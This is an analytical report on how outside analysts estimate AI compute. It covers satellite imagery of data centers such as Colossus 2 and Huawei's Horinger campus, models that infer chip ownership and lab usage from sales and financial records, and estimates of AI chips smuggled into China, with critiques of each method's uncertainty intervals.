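Satellite images are most useful for checking specific claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists used them to check an announcement by Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" of its Ajman site were complete. An image from April 3 shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The federation acknowledges in its guide that Khazna may have meant something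 narrower by "steel structures", but the company also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

Elon Musk's claims about Colossus 2 can be checked in a similar way. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported in January 2026 that Musk had announced the launch of the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI. Epoch AI's entry for that month lists 239 MW of IT power, with more cooling equipment still under construction. The announcement was premature if "gigawatt-scale" referred to planned capacity, and about four times too high if it referred to the chips then running.

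### Huawei's site at Horinger

China is a harder case because analysts have fewer permits and company disclosures to work with. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia mostly from images.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The North zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably don't house powerful AI chips and left them out. The cooling model put the IT power of the four remaining buildings, which have dense cooling, at 286 MW. Multiplying the total number of buildings by a typical capacity would have badly overestimated the campus's capacity.

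Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then assesses which of the four buildings were running. All four looked finished, with no construction around them. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts". A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color. These signs indicated that three buildings were in operation by August 2026. *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the fourth would open in December, because a local government announced in September that the building had passed a completion check, and installing the servers should take about three more months.

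Cooling capacity doesn't show how full the halls are, so Epoch AI multiplied its results by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area. This lowered the estimate for the four buildings from 286 to 216 MW, and for the three working ones to 170 MW. The adjustment is reasonable, but the percentage covers the whole district. If Huawei has filled the three working buildings, their computing power would be about a third higher than estimated.

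For the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed four months between sale and use. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C equals about 0.76 H100e. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, a much wider range than error in power alone would produce.

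The main result was that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval translates to between 3% and 13%, so Horinger would still be far smaller even if the estimate were badly wrong. The gap in electrical power is narrower, with Horinger having 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2. The rest of the difference comes from the efficiency of the chips, which can't be seen in an image.

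Two supporting claims are weaker. Cottier and Bye find their estimate plausible because the data center would need 11% of all the 910C chips sold by March 2026. This check can rule out an impossible number, but it isn't independent evidence, because they used the same sales data to choose the chips. Their claim that Horinger is "probably one of the largest" data centers in China depends on which sites their search missed. Comparing two sites also doesn't measure the gap between two countries, because China could have many more sites of this size.

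### How much of the world's compute the database covers

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. The database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September 2026.

An earlier dataset covered much less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected about 500 systems from company announcements, lists of supercomputers and web searches, and estimated that it covered 10 to 20% of the total. Companies had little reason to announce more than their largest systems, and some had reasons to keep quiet. Epoch AI can add a site without the owner's help if its cooling equipment has to be outdoors, which is probably the main reason Epoch AI's coverage is higher.

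The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Pilz and colleagues relied largely on counts of chips, which they checked against public estimates of production and of companies' purchases. Epoch AI measures computing capacity against its own database of chip sales. If that database underestimates world sales, the true coverage is below 46%. Circularity is also a risk, because Epoch AI's company totals for xAI and Amazon draw partly on its estimates for individual sites. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of that data when it infers a site's chips.

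Which systems a dataset misses matters as much as how many it misses. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covered 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and about 43% of Meta's chips but none of Apple's. Nvidia sells to many customers, who like to publicize new systems, while Google mostly uses its TPUs itself and discloses little about them. The dataset put 75% of computing power in the United States and 15% in China, but those shares are right only if the missing systems are distributed across countries in roughly the same way. Pilz and colleagues thought this was broadly true, and an outside estimate of China's total supported them. However, their dataset covered only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China.

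The newer database is biased too, because it favors large sites that opened in 2024 or later and accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. Many data centers below 100 MW are missing, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Dividing a country's total in the database by 0.46 therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of that country's compute.

### Public methods and paid models

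Analysts disagree about how much they can learn from satellite images. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from such images. The Federation of American Scientists, which describes their argument, recommends using images to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity, but not to measure compute. Epoch AI was more optimistic when it launched its database, writing of "surprisingly narrow margins". The evidence so far suggests that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power capacity. They still seem right about chip type, which Epoch AI mostly infers from sales and ownership.

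Paid models cover more facilities. SemiAnalysis tracks over 5,000 in four regions and, since September 2026, more than 1,000 in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, promise subscribers each building's tenant and a delivery schedule through 2032. These totals include ordinary data centers as well as AI sites, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is a good reason to count building by building. But outsiders can't check how SemiAnalysis identified a particular tenant, because it sells the model through a sales team and publishes only selected results.

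The two kinds of source sometimes cover the same site. Tan and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, visited the Ulanqab campus in September and put its first phase at 120 MW. Epoch AI's database lists 118 MW. The agreement is encouraging, and a visit is better evidence than an image, but both figures could come from the same statement by the campus's developer. Readers can check Epoch AI's published calculations for that shared origin, but only the seller, or perhaps a subscriber, can check a paid model.

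## Estimating who owns and who uses AI chips from sales and financial records

Analysts use sales and financial records to estimate how many chips a company owns, because satellite images can't give a total unless every building has been found, and nobody has found all of Google's. They estimate how many chips each designer has sold, divide those chips among the buyers, and then estimate how much computing power each AI lab can use. Epoch AI publishes a dataset for each step.

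### From revenue to chips sold

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, but every quarter it reports its revenue from AI computing hardware. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains Epoch AI's sales dataset, converts that revenue into chips:

Chips of one type sold = computing revenue × that type's share of the revenue ÷ its average price

Nvidia's comments to investors give a rough idea of the shares, and the prices come from press reports and analysts. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion outside China, or $25,000 per chip. The documentation estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which at that price would mean 5 million chips, a quarter more than Huang's number. An average price of $30,000 brings the estimate down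 to 4.2 million. Huang was probably rounding, and some of the revenue came from server parts, but the comparison suggests that even the best-documented chip count could be off by a quarter.

Counting Google's TPUs takes more steps because Google designs them for itself and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and perhaps 90% of those processors went to Google, so Google spent about $12 billion. The price of a TPU is secret, so You et al. estimate what it costs to make and add Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as profit, the price is 2.5 times the cost. They estimate that a TPUv7 sells for about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, at which the same money would buy 50% more chips.

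The number of Amazon's Trainium chips can't be estimated by dividing sales by price, because there are no sales. You et al. estimated that two large campuses held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and guessed that this was about half of the total. This gave an estimate of 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon later disclosed only 1.4 million.

### From chips sold to owners

Nvidia tells investors that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. The industry calls the largest American data center operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) "hyperscalers". Nvidia only sometimes includes Meta in its percentage, so "50%" can describe different groups of companies.

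To split the total, Epoch AI starts from estimates by Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks them against each company's capital expenditure, the money it spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but it means that Meta's capital spending is no longer independent evidence for the estimate. Epoch AI also gives the hyperscalers 3 to 6% more chips per dollar, because they seem to pay 5 to 10% less than other buyers.

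According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the five hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute, a figure given without an interval. Google alone has about 25%, or 5 million H100 equivalents. Its TPUs make up almost 4 million of that, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips.

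The method works better when a company publishes its chip count or power capacity. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of power capacity in 2024. That is 1,472 watts per chip, close to the 1,454 watts Epoch AI calculated separately from server specifications. For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW. Using the power each type of chip needs, Epoch AI estimated that about 497,000 chips were running at the end of the year, equal to 781,000 H100e. At typical rental prices, they would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

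The 90% interval for CoreWeave's estimated 781,000 H100e is 758,000 to 805,000, which looks too narrow. Epoch AI also checked the estimate by applying the computing power per megawatt at the Abilene site to CoreWeave's 850 MW, and got 734,000. That is below the interval, although Epoch AI describes the two figures as agreeing. Abilene also has newer chips than much of CoreWeave's fleet, so its ratio should have produced an overestimate.

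### From owners to users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so ownership records are of little help in estimating how many they use. Epoch AI estimates their compute from electrical power instead. For OpenAI, it starts with the 1.9 GW the company disclosed for the end of 2025 and assumes that the chips added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling that year. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e.

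Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by the going rental price of a chip, which gave 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. The agreement with the power method is encouraging because the two methods use mostly different evidence. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. The spending estimate is above the power method's interval, which ends at 485,000.

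For Google DeepMind, no one has published a power figure or a cloud bill, so the estimate depends on the ownership data:

4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 69% running × 46% for DeepMind = 1.58 million H100e

The 46% is mostly guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, which also runs search, advertising and other products. For Meta, it assumes that about 52% of the working chips go to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the rest mainly to the systems that choose posts and ads. It calls its range "vibe-sy", and its evidence for the split includes off-hand remarks on a podcast.

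Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these results for the end of 2025:

| Lab | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's power |
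| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 | Chip counts at the Colossus sites |

Google's and Meta's ranges are wide mainly because outsiders don't know how the two companies divide their chips internally. Nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty in DeepMind's range, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale, comes from guessing its share of Google's compute. About a quarter comes from how many of Google's chips were running, and the rest from how many Google owned. A brief statement from Google's finance chief about DeepMind's share could therefore narrow the range a lot, whereas better sales data would do little.

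There are already two versions of the SpaceXAI figure. Epoch AI's methodology gives 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. It also treats 554,000 H100e at the Colossus sites as certain, but the announced interval starts lower, at 551,000. The two results therefore probably come from different versions of the model. As of September 10, 2026, Epoch AI's changelog listed only the original release from a week earlier.

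All five figures describe December 2025, and some are badly out of date. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. About 1.1 million of that was available to SpaceX's own lab, because Anthropic had rented the older site.

### How guesses become an interval

Epoch AI produces these intervals with Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random sampling described earlier. Its model of Anthropic is a good example because the arithmetic is short:

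Compute = power × (Trainium2's share of the power × 754 + everything else's share × 977)

The power is in megawatts, and 754 and 977 are the H100e per megawatt for Trainium2 and the other kind of chip, respectively. If the program samples 1,200 MW and a Trainium2 share of 60%, the result is about 1.01 million H100e. If it next samples 1,700 MW and a share of 40%, the result is about 1.51 million. The real model also varies the two efficiency figures.

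Epoch AI set its range for Anthropic's power, 1.0 to 1.9 GW, by judging how wrong OpenAI's memo might be. For DeepMind's share of Google's compute in 2024, it chose 25 to 75%, which it called "a fairly unprincipled guess". Running the simulation more times makes the ends of the interval more stable but doesn't improve that guess.

An interval can also leave out a serious competing estimate. For Huawei's 2025 sales, You and colleagues preferred SemiAnalysis's figures, about 150,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C, because they were more detailed. Bernstein, an investment research firm, had estimated 350,000 of each. Bernstein's figures equal roughly 400,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. A reader who gives Bernstein's estimate at least a one-in-four chance of being right would need a wider interval.

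### Did OpenAI really have the most compute?

The intervals for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic overlap, but a reader can still estimate how likely it is that one lab was ahead of another. Assume that each estimate's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that being 50% too high is as likely as being too low by the same factor. A 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations, so the spread of each estimate is

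σ = ln(top of interval ÷ bottom of interval) ÷ 3.29

This gives 0.17 for OpenAI, 0.28 for DeepMind and 0.22 for Anthropic. The probability that lab A was ahead of lab B is then

P = Φ( ln(A's median ÷ B's median) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The correlation, ρ, is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. For OpenAI and Anthropic with independent errors, the logarithm is 0.38 and the square root is 0.275. OpenAI's lead is therefore 1.39 standard deviations, which corresponds to a probability of 92%.

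| Correlation between the errors | OpenAI ahead of DeepMind | OpenAI ahead of Anthropic | Anthropic at least 20% below OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 0 | 62% | 92% | 72% |
| +0.5 | 65% | 97% | 79% |

Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead" over DeepMind, which fits a probability of about 62%. It also wrote that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI, but US intelligence analysts reserve "almost certain" for probabilities of 95% or more. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the published intervals imply a probability below 95% that Anthropic was behind at all. If "well behind" means having at least 20% less compute, the intervals support only "likely".

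Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic could be more secure if the errors in its two estimates are correlated. Both power figures come from OpenAI, so if it measured whole facilities in one document, it probably did so in the other. Both estimates would then be too high, and OpenAI would still be ahead. Epoch AI also uses OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips to estimate the efficiency of Anthropic's fleet, so a mistake about that mix would affect both estimates. But if OpenAI exaggerated its own capacity and understated Anthropic's in the memo, the errors would run in opposite directions, and the true gap would be smaller than the estimates suggest.

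Epoch AI has other reasons for its confidence. A footnote in its methodology mentions that OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. This evidence makes a large gap more likely, though Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added much of its capacity late in the year. So "almost certainly" may be right, but readers can't draw that conclusion from the published ranges. Epoch AI could fix this by simulating the labs together, using the same draws for shared inputs, and publishing how often each lab ranks first.

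### Are the chips that companies bought running?

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its customer, which is often a server manufacturer rather than the company that will use them. A chip can therefore count as sold while it is still being built into a server, shipped or stored. Epoch AI assumes that chips usually begin operating between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. It says detailed evidence is lacking and relies mainly on CoreWeave, which reported an installation time of about three months in early 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year.

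The delay affects the ranking of the labs. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, only about 55% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, which lowers DeepMind's central estimate from 1.58 million to about 1.26 million H100e. OpenAI's estimate would change much less because it is based on power already in use.

Ed Zitron, a writer highly critical of the AI industry, thinks the delays are far longer. *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by cloud companies that "take years to install its GPUs". The best evidence is data on Microsoft that a source familiar with the company's capacity gave to Zitron and the *Guardian*. It shows about 2.2 million chips in operation, which Zitron values at around $50 billion and puts at 1.993 GW. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW was for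 AI chips.

The two figures of about 2 GW may not measure the same thing. Zitron's works out to 906 watts per chip, but most of the chips were H100s and H200s, which need about 1,450 watts each including servers and networking. Zitron may have counted only the power for the chips themselves. The other 10 GW at Microsoft isn't evidence of chips in storage, since a cloud company also needs power for ordinary servers.

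A better test is to compare the $50 billion with what Microsoft had bought. Nvidia's computing revenue from early 2022 through October 2025 was about $264 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly 21% of Nvidia's data center sales to Microsoft, which would be $55 billion. If Zitron's data describes August 2026, when the *Guardian* published it, Microsoft was then running about as many chips as it had bought by October 2025, some ten months earlier. That delay is longer than Epoch AI assumes, but it isn't years. Zitron couldn't confirm that the data included chips set aside for OpenAI, and if it didn't, the delay was shorter.

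Amazon has had similar problems. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) summarizes internal emails in which Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. Some sites had room for more racks but not enough electricity to run them, so Amazon stored the racks. It had also begun paying for hardware and taking ownership of it earlier in the supply chain, to keep scarce supplies from going to someone else. Amazon replied that storing hardware near its sites is normal practice and denied that it lacked an overall plan for installing it.

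Stories about these emails appeared in several languages, but the German summary and 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* both rely on the same Business Insider report, so they count as one source. The emails show how much hardware was arriving but not how long it waited. At $3 billion a month, a one-month wait would leave about $3 billion of racks in storage, while a one-year wait would leave $36 billion.

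Rental prices show that the chips aren't idle for lack of customers. 龙 cites an index on which an hour on a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, cost $6.01 in October, up 40% from January's low. This price rise undercuts Zitron's comparison of AI chips to the unsold Atari cartridges buried in New Mexico. But it doesn't show that the chips are running, because chips sitting in warehouses don't add to the rental supply, which may help keep prices high.

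Epoch AI argues that long delays would eventually reduce Nvidia's sales, since companies can't afford to keep buying chips they can't use. But strong sales could hide a growing stockpile for a year or more, because Amazon's new policy gives it a reason to buy early for as long as chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis disputes a related claim, that half of the US data centers due in 2026 are late, and blames it on forecasts that "take announcements at face value". That criticism doesn't address Zitron's evidence about Microsoft, which came from a source with data on Microsoft's chips.

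The worldwide figures make a one-year delay between sale and use hard to believe for every chip, at least for 2025. The stock of chips sold roughly tripled that year to 20 million H100e, so a uniform one-year delay would have left fewer than 7 million running in December. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI alone were using about 3.5 million, or about half of that, according to estimates that barely depend on the delay. CoreWeave was also renting out one new Nvidia system in February 2025, about three months after Nvidia's first large sales of the chip it uses.

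But many chips could have waited a long time before being used. If two-thirds of them waited a year and the rest were used immediately, about 11 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gets a similar figure, 12 million, by assuming that every chip waits two quarters. Billions of dollars of chips in warehouses are therefore compatible with the lower of its two worldwide estimates, but not with the higher one of 16 million.

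Company accounts aren't yet detailed enough to settle the question. Companies normally record equipment that isn't in use under "construction in progress", but they also record half-finished buildings there and often report only the combined total. *Where Are All The Data Centers*, an earlier article in Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, complains that the hyperscalers disclose neither how many data centers they have built nor how much capacity is available. To settle the dispute, Microsoft or Amazon would have to publish how many AI chips of each type it had received and how many it had switched on as of the same date.

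## Estimating the number of chips smuggled to China

Analysts have to estimate the total number of smuggled chips from the cases that prosecutors, reporters and customs officers happen to find.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, and from April to July 2025 it also blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

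China had acquired roughly 1.1 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggling therefore supplied about a fifth of China's compute at the bottom of the interval and almost 60% at the top. Export controls look like a partial success under the low estimate and a failure under the high one.

Epoch AI built two models to estimate the number of smuggled chips. One starts with chips that left the legal supply chain outside China, and the other with chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two models should give similar totals.

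### Chips that left the legal supply chain

The diversion model starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the total.

| Case | Alleged H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Press investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
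| All others | about 28,000 | Indictments and press reports |

Prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of that hardware in China, or about 29,000 H100e at the same average price. It also alleges that "most" of the servers went there, so Epoch AI samples a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. That range is a reasonable interpretation of the indictment, but it depends on prosecutors' allegations.

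The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at its data centers. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage or in a room that Nvidia never inspected. Epoch AI considers it possible that any number of them, from zero to all 50,000, went to China.

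Epoch AI attributes only Hao Global's 1,776 chips on the list to a plea deal, and they make up less than 1% of the total. The 282,000 H100e are therefore not all "confirmed", because the total also relies on an accusation and a stock discrepancy, neither of which is an admission of a crime.

### How the detection rate drives the answer

To get from allegations to a total, the model makes two adjustments:

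Smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Using the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate, which leaves about 153,000. The final estimate then depends on the amount of undetected smuggling.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
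|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

The same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%. Its simulation, which varies all the inputs, gives an estimate of 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The 25% figure comes partly from estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a regular chip smuggler can also trace the smuggler's earlier shipments. This reasoning makes sense, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

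Using one detection rate for all smuggling is also questionable. A billion-dollar scheme probably leaves more evidence than a dealer with a few dozen chips. If most of the large schemes are already public, dividing their volume by 25% adds several nonexistent schemes the size of Supermicro's to the estimate. But other large cases may still be under investigation. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

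The report also gives two different 90% intervals for the detection rate, 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote. The model probably used the footnote's range, because the footnote gives a median of 24.5%, which is the midpoint between 10% and 60% on a logarithmic scale (√(10 × 60) = 24.5). The midpoint between 10% and 80% would be 28%. The difference matters most at the low end of the smuggling estimate, where using 60% instead of 80% raises the implied total from 190,000 to 255,000 H100e.

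Future cases can help narrow the range. If investigators had already found 80% of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, only about 38,000 H100e would remain undiscovered, so one new case from that period a third the size of Supermicro's would rule that rate out. If they had found only 10%, well over a million H100e would remain, and several years without another big case from that period would make that rate hard to believe.

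### Chips for sale in China

Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. The resale model uses this kind of evidence:

Chips smuggled per year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of chips that go through vendors

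For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It estimates that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Middle values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips, or about 146,000 including chips that bypass vendors. The average from Epoch AI's simulation is higher because a few vendors sell far more than the rest. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips during the three months when the H20 was blocked.

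The number of chips per vendor is the weakest input, since the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. The *Journal* spoke to 25 of the distributors and the *Times* to 11 of the stores. Several dealers may also advertise the same server, or sell it to one another before it reaches a user. Reporters published fewer counts of vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for that year to between 20 and 200 vendors. Because the evidence describes sellers, it can't establish whether a particular lab, such as DeepSeek, has smuggled chips.

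Over both years, the resale model gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined interval is narrower

Epoch AI's program combines the models by drawing one random result from each in every run and averaging them, with more weight on the diversion model. The two models seldom both produce extremely high results in the same run, so the averages are less extreme. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom in the diversion model and ten times in the resale model, but 5.5 times in the combined estimate.

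Averaging also raises the median, because both models produce a few very large totals. The combined 660,000 is closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, even though the diversion model has more weight. Epoch AI acknowledges both effects.

As with colleagues' estimates, the narrower interval is justified only if the two models' errors are largely unrelated. If the models are rival accounts and one is wrong, the program should instead pick one model at random in each run, which keeps the extreme values.

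The choice makes a large difference. The table assumes that each model's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that diversion gets 60% of the weight.

| How the models are combined | Median H100e | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, unrelated errors | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million | 5 |
| Average, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 630,000 | 230,000–1.7 million | 7 |
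| One model picked at random in each run | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million | 10 |

The top row almost exactly matches the published result, which suggests that Epoch AI treated the two models' errors as unrelated, but they are probably related. Both models rely on many of the same news stories, and five small cases appear in both lists of evidence. The *Financial Times* report that informs the resale model repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of those servers also appear in the indictment. Both models also depend on the mix of chips. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so overestimating the share of B200s would make both totals too high.

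Epoch AI corrected a similar problem inside the resale model. It had split 2025 into three periods and drawn a separate random value for each, which made the year's range too narrow. It fixed this by adding a random factor that all three periods share. The combination of the two models needs a similar correction. Until that is made, an interval of about 200,000 to 1.8 million would be safer to quote.

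### Three estimates with shared evidence

Epoch AI's total is close to two earlier estimates, which appears to support it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, also covers 2025.

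| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk took CNAS's figure for 2024 and added its own simulation of 2025, which was similar to CNAS's. Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's number of vendors for 2024 and its range for chips per vendor. If CNAS overestimated how many chips a typical vendor sells, all three totals are probably too high.

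ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also share their most important case. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, and Supermicro accounts for half of Epoch AI's list of allegations. People behind both earlier estimates also gave Epoch AI feedback on its report, which makes the three estimates even less independent. Even independent estimates could easily have agreed, because the top of CNAS's interval is 40 times the bottom.

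ChinaTalk counted CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), but some of the chips were probably A100s, which are older and slower. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e.

In a more independent check of ChinaTalk's estimate, a colleague calculated China's total compute from what its AI models need for training and use. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips make up only 16% of that total. Doubling the number of smuggled chips would raise the total to about 3.3 million, well within ChinaTalk's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the agreement is weak evidence for the smuggling estimate.

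By October 2026, at least one account had left out the uncertainty. Tavenner wrote that, according to one estimate, smugglers had moved "over 450,000 advanced AI chips" into China in two years, but didn't name the estimate or give a range. The number could be ChinaTalk's 452,000, which counts H100e rather than chips, or Epoch AI's separate count of 466,000 chips, which has an interval from 211,000 to 1.1 million.

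### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on reporters finding dealers or prosecutors finding smugglers. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap for 2024–25 between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, that would buy roughly 140,000 to 210,000 H100e.

A plausible reason for the higher Chinese figure is that smugglers have to deceive officials in Malaysia, which is under US pressure to stop them, but have less to fear from Chinese customs. Malaysian customs officers have caught smugglers misdeclaring shipments. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 AI servers declared as ordinary computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports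 another shipment, declared as electric components. Each shipment was worth about 0.4% of the gap.

Some of the gap may not be smuggling, since the two countries' customs rules may differ and some of the servers may not contain restricted chips. Adding the gap to the 282,000 H100e in alleged smuggling cases could also count some chips twice, because Megaspeed's data centers are in Malaysia. But if most of the gap is smuggled chips, this one route carried well over 100,000 H100e, which makes very low totals across all routes hard to defend. The gap doesn't help much in choosing between totals of 400,000 and 1.5 million.

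A second customs-based estimate gives a somewhat higher total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 is in China, including chips made there. Chinese companies own about 5% according to sales data, which excludes smuggling. With 20 million H100e worldwide, the difference is roughly 900,000 H100e. Both percentages are rounded and may cover different periods, so this is only a rough check.

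Counting only documented shipments gives a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. It counted only chips explicitly named in the records, and it warns that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

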